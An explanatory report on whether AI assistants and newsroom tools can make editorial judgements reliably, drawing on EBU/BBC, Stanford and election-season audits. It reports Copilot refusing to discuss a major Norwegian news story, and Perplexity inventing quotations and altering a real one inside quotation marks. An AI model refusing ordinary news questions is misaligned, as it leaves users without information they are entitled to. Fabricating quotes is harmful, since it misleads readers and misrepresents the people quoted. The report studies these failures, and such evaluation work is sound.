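# Can AI systems make the editorial judgements of journalism reliably?

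## What editorial judgement is, and what reliability would mean

Editorial judgement is the work of deciding what to publish, when, and with what evidence, context and emphasis. Whoever makes these decisions answers for them to an employer, to the audience and, in some countries, to a regulator. For most of the history of news, that person worked for a newspaper, a news agency or a broadcaster. In the past few years, companies have handed part of the work to software built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. AI assistants, meaning chatbots and search summaries that answer the public's questions, have to select which facts about an event to include. Newsrooms use the same kind of software to draft headlines and condense articles. Whether this software can make editorial decisions reliably depends a good deal on the decision, because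 even a small news story requires several different kinds.

### One story and its decisions

In a hypothetical case, a tank at a water-treatment works starts leaking chlorine at 10.40 on a Tuesday morning, 400 metres from a primary school.

The local newsroom first learns of trouble from a parent's post about a smell and two fire engines. A reporter has to judge that this post, among several hundred other posts, emails and press releases, deserves a phone call. Professional codes offer little help with noticing such a story. The nearest thing to a rule in the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), a voluntary American code, is that a journalist's highest obligation is to serve the public, which favours calling the fire service over rewriting the council's press release.

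Under the same code, journalists should then verify information before releasing it, going to original sources where they can. PBS, the American public broadcaster, generally expects its producers to have at least two authoritative, independent sources. Independence is the difficult requirement. If the head teacher confirms a chlorine leak because a fire officer told her about it, the two of them count as one source.

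The editor now has to judge the story's newsworthiness, which is how much it deserves an audience's limited attention compared with everything else journalists could report. That means deciding whether the leak should replace the council budget at the top of the site, and whether to send it to 40,000 phones as a notification. The Society of Professional Journalists asks its members to weigh the public's need for information against potential harm, and to avoid pandering to lurid curiosity. Its code has no rule for ranking a leak against a budget, so the editor relies on experience.

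"Chlorine is leaking near the school" may be accurate and still not tell a parent whether the wind is carrying the gas towards the playground, or whether to drive there. Those missing facts are context, and without them a true statement would mislead a non-expert. By the evening, when residents are blaming the operator, context also includes the operator's reply, because fairness requires it. British broadcasters have a legal duty under *Broadcast Code Section 5*, from the UK media regulator Ofcom, to report news with "due impartiality", which means not favouring a side, to a degree that suits the subject. The BBC now puts impartiality first in its Editorial Guidelines, ahead of accuracy, according to *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, a report in the trade publication Broadcast on the version due to take effect in September 2025. In the first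 hour of a chemical leak, most editors would probably put accuracy first.

Somebody also writes the headline, choosing what to stress and in which words. This choice is called framing. "Pupils stay indoors after chlorine leak" and "Toxic gas cloud near school" could both describe the same facts, but parents would react to them differently. The Society of Professional Journalists asks journalists to take special care not to oversimplify when they promote, preview or summarise a story, and that covers most of what automatic summaries do.

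Deciding when to publish is harder. At 10.55 the newsroom has one solid source, and parents are already getting into their cars. The society holds that "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy", but publishing nothing has drawbacks too. A sensible editor might publish the one confirmed fact and say plainly what nobody knows yet.

At 12.15 the fire service widens the area in which people should stay indoors, and the first version of the story is wrong. Under the American code, journalists should correct mistakes promptly and prominently, but the code has no legal force. Ofcom, a regulator, can find a broadcaster in breach of its rules. In *BBC News at Six, BBC 1, 26 February 2021, 1800*, it found that the BBC had broken two rules, one by misstating Alex Salmond's view on whether Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, should resign, and the other by failing to acknowledge or correct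 the mistake on air.

### How a language model comes to answer

A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets those probabilities using text from before a cut-off date, so a model on its own has no information about a chlorine leak that began this morning. It can still write a fluent paragraph about chlorine and schools, because fluency comes from patterns in older text and doesn't require a report from the scene.

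An assistant gets the report through retrieval. When a parent asks whether the school is safe, the system runs one or more web searches based on the question, fetches documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of that input, often with links.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how much this adds in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. When they switched web search off in a follow-up experiment, accuracy was 51–61%, compared with 89–97% with search on. Guessing among five options would give 20%. More than 70% of all errors came from retrieving the wrong source or nothing relevant. Given the right article, the models almost always extracted the right answer.

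Much of an assistant's editorial work happens in the search step, before the model writes anything. If the search returns an article about an earlier leak at the same works, the model may summarise it faultlessly and still describe the wrong event. The search also cannot return what publishers withhold. Nielsen (2026), a researcher on news media, cites a count by the company Buzzstream in which 71% of top news sites blocked AI retrieval bots, and he worries that public relations material will fill the gap. Suzgun and colleagues describe their test as a favourable case because the BBC's pages are prominent on the open web.

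Timing also changes. A newsroom can hold a story for ten minutes while a reporter rings the fire service. An assistant replies within seconds, so it can wait only by abstaining, either by declining to answer or by telling the user that something is not yet known.

### Where AI makes these decisions now

**Assistants.** Across the markets in its annual survey, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called them their main source. Press Gazette, reporting on the same survey, noted no growth in the UK or the US. In November, *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarised a separate survey of six countries, in which 9% used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. These shares are small, but the users delegate a lot, including the checking of sources. In the Reuters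 Institute's data, 35% of them use chatbots to get the latest news, 34% to summarise it, and 33% to assess whether a news source is reliable.

**Automatic summaries and notifications.** Many more people see AI-written news without looking for it. In the survey that Simon describes, 57% had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. People also see such text on their phones and in social media feeds. The Reuters Institute observed that Google restricts its AI summaries for searches squarely about breaking news and shows original reporting instead, although it allows them for background questions about the same events. Here a technology company is making an editorial decision about when to publish.

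When newsrooms use AI tools, a journalist usually handles the output before it reaches the audience. *Gen AI and Journalism* (Attard, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a BBC tool in which staff use a single approved prompt to get a summary, then edit and review it. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists headline generators at Forbes, Reuters and the Associated Press. It also lists prompts used earlier in the editorial process to check a document for something controversial, surprising or novel, which amounts to a first assessment of newsworthiness. Estimates of how many journalists use such tools vary widely. *Gen AI and Journalism* cites one survey in which 49.4% of journalists used AI daily and another in which 63% of Australian journalists had not used generative AI at work in the past year. The J·Index, a database profiled in the Reuters Institute's *This journalist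 built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption*, has examples from 142 countries.

Published articles give firmer evidence than surveys. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but this one flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. Weather articles had the highest average AI score of any topic, and the detector flagged 81% of those published by one chain, Advance Publications. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, 193 carried no disclosure of AI use by the author.

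Russell and colleagues then checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. AI use may not explain the whole gap. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, against 1.7% in larger ones, and small newspapers tend to have fewer editors to catch errors, whether made by people or AI.

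Emergency agencies send warnings directly to phones, radios and sirens in an area, and a language model can draft, shorten or translate the text. The figures above don't cover this use, and headcounts would be a poor guide to it because one message can reach a whole town.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Some of the decisions in the leak story can be checked against a fact. If the tank held chlorine, a system that names another gas is wrong. Reliability here means correctness, which is the easiest kind to test and the kind that Suzgun and colleagues measured. Even this depends on the format of the question, as accuracy fell by 16–17% on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from five options.

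No fact settles whether a story about a leak should lead a news site. The best available standard is what competent editors would do, so a test of an AI system compares its choices with theirs. Reliability then means agreement with editors, which can't reach 100% because good editors disagree with each other. A system can also agree with the editors and still choose badly if they share a blind spot.

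A third meaning of reliability is consistency. A model picks its words partly by chance, so two parents who type the same question a minute apart can get different advice. If it tells one to stay away and the other to come and collect her child, it is unreliable whichever answer is right. But consistency alone is weak evidence of good judgement, because a system that called every story urgent would also be consistent.

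Measuring agreement takes some care, since two judges will often coincide by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose an editor and an AI system each sort 100 incoming stories into "urgent" and "can wait". Each marks 10 as urgent, but only 4 of their choices match. They also agree on 84 stories that can wait, so their observed agreement is 88%. By chance, they would both say "urgent" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "can wait" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), or 82% together. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.33. A system that never marked anything urgent would agree with the editor on 90 of the 100 stories, but its kappa would be 0.

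In a real case with nearly the same raw agreement as the newsroom example, Russell and colleagues checked Pangram against a second detector on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI-generated. The two programs agreed on 88.2%. Because the split was even, chance agreement was 50%, so kappa was 0.764, more than twice the figure in the newsroom example. News is full of rare, important events, and for these raw agreement makes almost any system look more reliable than it is.

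### What an average error rate leaves out

Kappa in this basic form still counts every disagreement equally, and so does an ordinary error rate. Getting the year of the school's opening wrong counts the same as telling parents that there is no danger while an official warning is in force, which is called false reassurance. A system could halve its error rate by fixing only mistakes like the wrong year, without making the parents any safer.

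Average accuracy can also hide that some users get more errors than others. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots, which answered 89–91% of questions correctly in five of the languages and 79% in Hindi. For the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Reliability also depends on whether everyone gets the same error at once. Say 5,000 parents look for information about the leak, and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 250 parents get a wrong answer, and two neighbours who compare notes will both be wrong only once in 400 times. If all 5,000 rely on one system that fetches the same page for everyone, and that page is outdated on five mornings out of 100, they all get a wrong answer on those mornings and the right answer on the rest. The average error rate is the same in both cases. Real assistants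 probably fall between these extremes, since their wording varies by chance but their users share a search index.

The size of each system's audience matters for the same reason. In the February 2026 test, GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%, while the best system, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%. The unweighted average of all six systems was about 88%, higher than either OpenAI model's score, yet ChatGPT had by far the most users, over 800 million a week. All these models now have successors, but when one product dominates the market, an unweighted average can still misrepresent the reliability that most users experience.

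Checking a second assistant offers some protection, because Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots draw on substantially different pools of sources. Opening the original article is better, but fewer than half of the people who use chatbots for news say they do so regularly. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source.

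## Factual accuracy: how often AI answers about the news are right

Most people who get news from a chatbot don't regularly open the original article, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake in the answer. Two large tests have measured how often the answers are right, and their headline results seem to conflict, largely because the teams used different standards for a good answer. Journalists at public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they read. In the February 2026 audit by Suzgun and colleagues, a mostly Stanford-based team, four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of questions correctly.

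### What 271 journalists found in 2,709 answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to trip the assistants up. Each broadcaster asked for answers from its own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' software from their websites lifted the block for the test, so the assistants had better access than usual.

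The broadcasters' journalists then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialisation, which is adding words that imply an opinion or value judgement absent from the cited source
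- context, judged by the needs of a non-expert reader

On each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that clear evidence supported every significant issue.

At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had some issue, significant or minor. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The AI systems seriously confused opinion with fact in 6% of answers.

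| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, quotations aside | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini raises the average considerably; the other three assistants average about 34%. Excluding quotations, Gemini also had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, so its last place is almost entirely due to sourcing. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to any specific page. In 54%, it used a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link, or with a link to somewhere else. None of the other assistants did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that its own prompt may be responsible, because Gemini may have responded to "use our sources" by naming the broadcaster without using its articles.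 If so, people who ask an ordinary question would see this fault less often.

A useless link stops the reader from checking a statement but doesn't make the statement false, so the 20% figure is a better starting point than the 45% for judging how often the assistants got the facts wrong. Leaving quotations aside, the journalists rated about 50% of the answers completely accurate, 31% as having minor inaccuracies and 17% as having significant ones. They answered "don't know" for the rest.

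Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed quotations to the Unite union and the city council that appear in none of the cited articles and seem to be invented. It also changed a real quotation from Unite's general secretary, "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation", but kept the quotation marks.

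### Which questions went wrong

Some questions caused far more trouble than others. These are the shares of answers with a significant issue of any kind except sourcing:

| Worst | | Best | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump was starting a trade war | 48% | Number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's origins | 14% |
| Reasons for the US bombing of Yemen | 46% | Reasons for the NASA astronauts' long stay in space | 16% |
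| Trump's method of calculating tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's avoidance of suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's reasons for wanting Greenland | 16% |
| Whether climate change is easing | 38% | Whether Türkiye belongs to the EU | 18% |

The hard questions concern figures that kept changing, long chains of events, or claims that need to be attributed to someone, while the easy ones mostly have a stable answer. Even so, nearly one in ten answers had a serious fault on one easy question that needs only the word "three", though the fault could be in the tone or the added background rather than the number.

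Out-of-date information was one of the most common factual errors. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. At the end of that month, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

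Some errors were about the law, and a reader might act on them. Gemini wrote in an answer to the BBC that a new rule would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the rule covered their sale and supply. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy and named Czech Radio as its source, but Czech law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

Even a careful reader would struggle to catch mistakes like these. The journalists' feedback to the EBU suggested that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because the links often did not lead to the evidence.

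### Whether the assistants had improved

The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. Over six months, the share of answers in its tests with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone with samples of 362 and 237 answers. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this is much weaker evidence of improvement, because samples of this size could easily differ by six points by chance. Nearly all of that fall came from Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. The gains were clearer in context, where significant problems fell from 22% to 13%, and in separating opinion from fact, where they fell from 12% to 3%.

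Two changes in method make the comparison less reliable, and they probably work in opposite directions. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the earlier round but free ones in 2025, which may have made the later results look worse. The 22 broadcasters also had to fix their questions further in advance, so fewer questions were about stories that were still developing. Assistants do badly on such stories, so having fewer of them would make the later results look better.

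Over the same period the assistants almost stopped refusing to answer. Refusals fell from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the international one, or 17 of 3,113 questions, including those that broadcasters had added. Some refusals were unhelpful. Copilot refused to discuss the Frosta case with the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, although the case, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, was one of Norway's biggest news stories. But 20% of answers contained significant inaccuracies, so the assistants were answering many questions they should have declined.

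### Same-day news, one fact at a time

Suzgun and colleagues gave their chatbots a narrower task. Each day, a program collected the top 15 articles from each of the six BBC language services, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash used them to write 25 multiple-choice questions per language. Each question was about one detail, such as the city that hosted the second round of US-brokered talks between Russia and Ukraine, or the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur. The four wrong options were plausible and close to the correct answer, such as a slightly different figure or the right statement attributed to the wrong person.

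The last two columns of the table concern questions that contained a deliberate mistake, which the researchers put to only four of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | All languages | Hindi | Right despite a mistake in the question | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
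| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | – | – |

These scores are a real advance on those from RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes in English, on which the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and somewhat over 80% in 2024. The differences between chatbots are also large enough to matter in practice. Gemini 3 Flash gets about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead over Grok 4 means little, however, because a model may find its own questions slightly easier.

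Real users don't get five options to choose from. On 6 April 2026, the team asked one day's questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with them to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three AI graders marked the answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini about 22, which suggests that the weaker model had relied heavily on eliminating options. The chatbots' ranking did not change. The 29–30% of answers marked wrong were not all false statements, because the graders also failed replies such as "I could not find this", which a newsroom would treat very differently from an invented figure.

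Every model did worst in Hindi. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers. The models had no trouble with Hindi itself. In a typical failure, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the search returned an English-language trade site with the commonly quoted figure of 10–12%, and the model answered 10%.

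Part of the gap may come from the design of the test. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which were hard for the chatbots in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages. When they compared stories on the same topic, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

Suzgun and colleagues also sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a related source with different details, as with the mariners. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. Three language models did the sorting, and all three agreed on just over half the cases, so the percentages are rough, but search failures would still predominate even if many answers were misclassified.

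Confusion about dates accounted for only 1.8% of these errors, which is surprising given the answers about Pope Francis. Some date errors were probably counted in the larger category of wrong sources. The wording of the questions may also have prevented some, because each one began by stating the day's date ("Today is February 10, 2026"), which people rarely do when they ask a chatbot about the news.

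### Questions that contain a mistake

People misremember names and mix up events, so many of their questions contain a false premise, a wrong assumption that a good answer corrects. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of a set of English-language questions over four days. One question was based on a BBC article, which reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. They changed the question to ask for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation". The correct choice was then a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer", but a chatbot that simply matches the number to the topic will choose 53%.

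The four chatbots in this experiment scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same days and 19–70% on questions altered to include a false premise. GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing, and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which noticed the false premise most often, still accepted it 20% of the time.

Noticing a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises in its reasoning but still picked a wrong option in many of those cases. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but gave the most correct answers, largely because its searches found the right facts. The multiple-choice score may therefore underrate Claude and Gemini 3 Pro. If a chatbot tells its user that the Heritage Foundation doesn't seem to be the source of the figure, it has done much of what a good reporter would do, even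 if it then picks the wrong option. This applies less to GPT-5, which noticed the problem in only 36% of cases.

The researchers describe this part of their work as suggestive, since it covers 100 questions per model in one language, all written to mislead. Well-known falsehoods may also be easier to handle than one person's memory errors. Huo (August 2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Fact-checkers have usually written about falsehoods that circulate widely, so a search can find a rebuttal, but there is no published rebuttal of a detail that one person misremembered while typing a question.

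Training assistants to challenge their users more often could also make them reject premises that are true. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle and the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this had not happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

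### How 45% flawed and 90% correct can both be true

The two tests covered different products. The EBU lists GPT-4o as the model behind the free ChatGPT in mid-2025 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the one behind Gemini. It lists no model for Copilot or Perplexity, which didn't let free users choose one. Most of the models in the 2026 audit were newer, and the researchers used them through programming interfaces with web search switched on. Some of the difference in results must come from these improvements.

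The scoring probably matters more. Suzgun and colleagues checked only whether the chatbot had picked the right detail, so a correct answer with a dead link passed their test but failed the EBU's. Their format also excluded questions like "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which have no single correct option and require careful attribution.

On factual accuracy alone, the EBU study and the audit found error rates of the same order, so the conflict between them mostly disappears. The EBU study found significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers. In the audit, chatbots got about 12% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and 29–30% when they had to answer in their own words. Despite its alarming headline, the EBU study therefore has the lower error rate when the assistants write freely. That difference doesn't show much, because the audit asked for obscure details and counted admissions of ignorance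 as errors.

The audit also used the BBC's article as the answer key. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The usual figure, 4,096 km, corresponded to a different option, so a chatbot that chose that option was marked wrong. Strictly speaking, the audit measures agreement with the BBC, though in nearly all cases an answer that agrees with the BBC will also be right.

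The remaining difference is the unit of measurement. The audit scored one fact at a time, whereas the journalists rated whole answers containing many facts, and small error rates add up. If each statement in an answer is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then the chance that an answer of n statements contains at least one error is

1 − pⁿ

If a system gets 98% of its statements right (p = 0.98) and each answer contains 20 statements (n = 20), about a third of its answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). With five statements per answer, about 10% would, and with 40, 55% would. Longer answers therefore score worse on this measure even when each statement is just as reliable.

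The same calculation can convert an error rate per answer into one per statement. The EBU did not count statements, but if its answers had contained 20 each, a 20% rate of significant inaccuracy would mean that about 98.9% of statements were free of such errors. A press office could then truthfully advertise the system as 99% accurate, even though it misleads people in one answer out of five.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is probably false, because an assistant that summarises the wrong article will get many statements wrong at once. If 100 answers of 20 statements each contained 40 wrong statements, the error rate would again be 2%. Scattered at random, those errors would affect about 33 answers, but if they were concentrated as much as possible, they would fill two answers and leave the other 98 without errors. Since most errors in the audit began with a bad search,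 real answers probably show some of this clustering. The share of flawed answers would then be lower than the formula predicts, but each flawed answer would contain more errors on average.

### Human journalists make mistakes too

Newspaper stories also often contain errors. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed about 4,800 people who had been sources for local stories in 14 American newspapers. They reported errors in 61% of the stories.

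That is higher than the 45% for AI assistants, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Maier's respondents had first-hand knowledge of the events, and often of the interview itself, so they could spot a wrong job title that an outside reader would miss. They could also report matters of judgement, such as missing information or misplaced emphasis, and some had an interest in how the story made them look. Russell and colleagues, by contrast, found false claims in only 5% of the articles labelled human-written that they checked. Both results concern newspaper journalism, and the twelvefold difference between them probably has more to do with who did the checking and what they counted than with the newspapers. People named in AI answers would presumably find more errors in them than the broadcasters' journalists did.

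The broadcasters were not neutral graders either. The EBU report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is one of several media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them but would not correct for a general dislike of all four. In a fairer test, graders would mark a mix of AI answers and journalists' explanatory pieces on the same questions, without knowing which were which. Neither study did this. Suzgun and colleagues considered a human comparison but found it impractical to have people and chatbots answer the day's questions at the same time.

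The right human benchmark also isn't obvious. A member of the public with a search engine and two minutes might do worse than Gemini 3 Flash at finding the time and place of a car crash in Kanpur, but the reporter who covered the crash would do better. The chatbot may be an improvement for people who would otherwise have searched for themselves, but probably not for those who would have read the article.

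The EBU argues that all news organisations err but have "robust processes to identify, acknowledge and correct those errors". This description is generous to newspapers. Maier's *Setting the Record Straight* (2007) found that newspapers had published corrections for fewer than 2% of the articles in which news sources had identified factual errors.

People are less able to challenge an error about them when it comes from an AI assistant than when a news outlet publishes it. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called it unfair to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint. If the BBC had published the sentence,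 the police could have read it, complained and won a correction visible to later readers. But an assistant gives its answer to one person, so the police would normally never learn of it.

### Assistants in late 2026

Neither test covers the newest models, and the EBU's data are a year and a half old. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an account of the project by the German broadcaster DW, mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis. But the EBU was still relying on the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no newer round seems to have appeared since.

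The closest thing to current evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the public radio network NPR that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong. The story drew on a study in which the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and search summaries, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports the study's finding that, in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

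On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings. ChatGPT was more accurate than Claude here, but Claude had been more accurate than GPT-5 in the February audit of same-day news. Different model versions may explain some of this reversal, but a good score on one kind of news question evidently does not reliably predict a good score on another.

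Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME in September, reported that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers as errors is likely to give a much higher figure than counting only wrong ones.

In October, the Washington Post gave six chatbots a harder task, asking them to list every race and candidate for addresses in every county in the United States. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes the newspaper's analysis of more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. A complete guide contains dozens of names and offices, so even small error rates can add up. In 48% of cases the chatbots failed to give the congressional district for the address. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude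 presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

These election figures cannot be compared directly with the 20% from 2025, because the questions and standards differ, but they do show that newer models have not eliminated the problem. Schaul and Duncan also found that the chatbots often took their mistakes from websites whose incorrect information appeared to be partly AI-generated, a cause of error that better models alone may not fix.

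## Verification: knowing what is established and when to wait

A lucky guess and a carefully checked report score the same on a test of factual accuracy, but an editor would treat them very differently. Suppose that at 10.45, before anyone has spoken to the fire service, a reporter writes that the gas near the primary school is chlorine, because water-treatment works often store it. She is right, but she had no grounds to publish. If she works this way every day, she will eventually publish something false with the same confidence. Verification means getting those grounds and noticing when they are missing.

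### What a reporter does and what a search can do

To verify the leak, the reporter goes to the original source, the fire officer or the plant's engineer, rather than the parent who smelled something, and then looks for independent confirmation. She also contacts the operator and the school, since either may know something that changes the story. She attributes each claim so that readers can see that "the leak is contained" is the operator's statement and not an established fact. If the evidence still falls short, she waits to publish.

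A system that works only from retrieved text can do part of this. It can follow links back to a press release or a court judgment in many languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told Huo that some conspiracy theories had been rebutted only in Turkish, and that a chatbot found and summarised the rebuttal for him. Such a system can also attribute every claim, if its designers want it to.

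The system can't ring the fire service, though, and no search will find what the fire officer knows unless someone has published it. The system can get independent confirmation only when two people with separate knowledge have already put it online, and it can wait only by abstaining.

### Why ten pages are not ten confirmations

Search results make independent confirmation look easy, because a popular claim turns up on many pages. Whether those pages add anything depends on where each writer got the claim. Suppose that a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and that an outlet which checks for itself is four times as likely to report it if it is true. One report then raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second outlet with its own source multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. After n independent reports,

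odds that the claim is true = 4ⁿ to 1

so ten of them would leave almost no room for doubt. But if nine of the ten outlets simply copied the first, they would have published the same story whether or not it was true. Their reports multiply the odds by one, and the probability stays at 80%.

In June 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tracked a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The Telegraph in Britain and News.com.au in Australia published the claim, it filled search results, and chatbots then treated it as fact. Limiting chatbots to sites rated trustworthy would not have helped much, because NewsGuard gives News.com.au a score of 100 out of 100.

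Propagandists can create the same effect deliberately. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. An audit in NewsGuard's list of reports found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

Software can sometimes detect when reports share an origin. When the researchers in Huo's story asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT objected, as a good sub-editor would have, that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data.

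### NewsGuard's repeated tests

Since July 2024, NewsGuard has regularly tested whether leading chatbots repeat false claims circulating in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains the method. Each round uses ten claims, and analysts put every claim to every chatbot in three ways:

- An innocent prompt asks neutrally about the claim. In August 2025, as The Decoder reported, one such question was whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep.
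- A leading prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for more detail. It might ask why Grosu said this.
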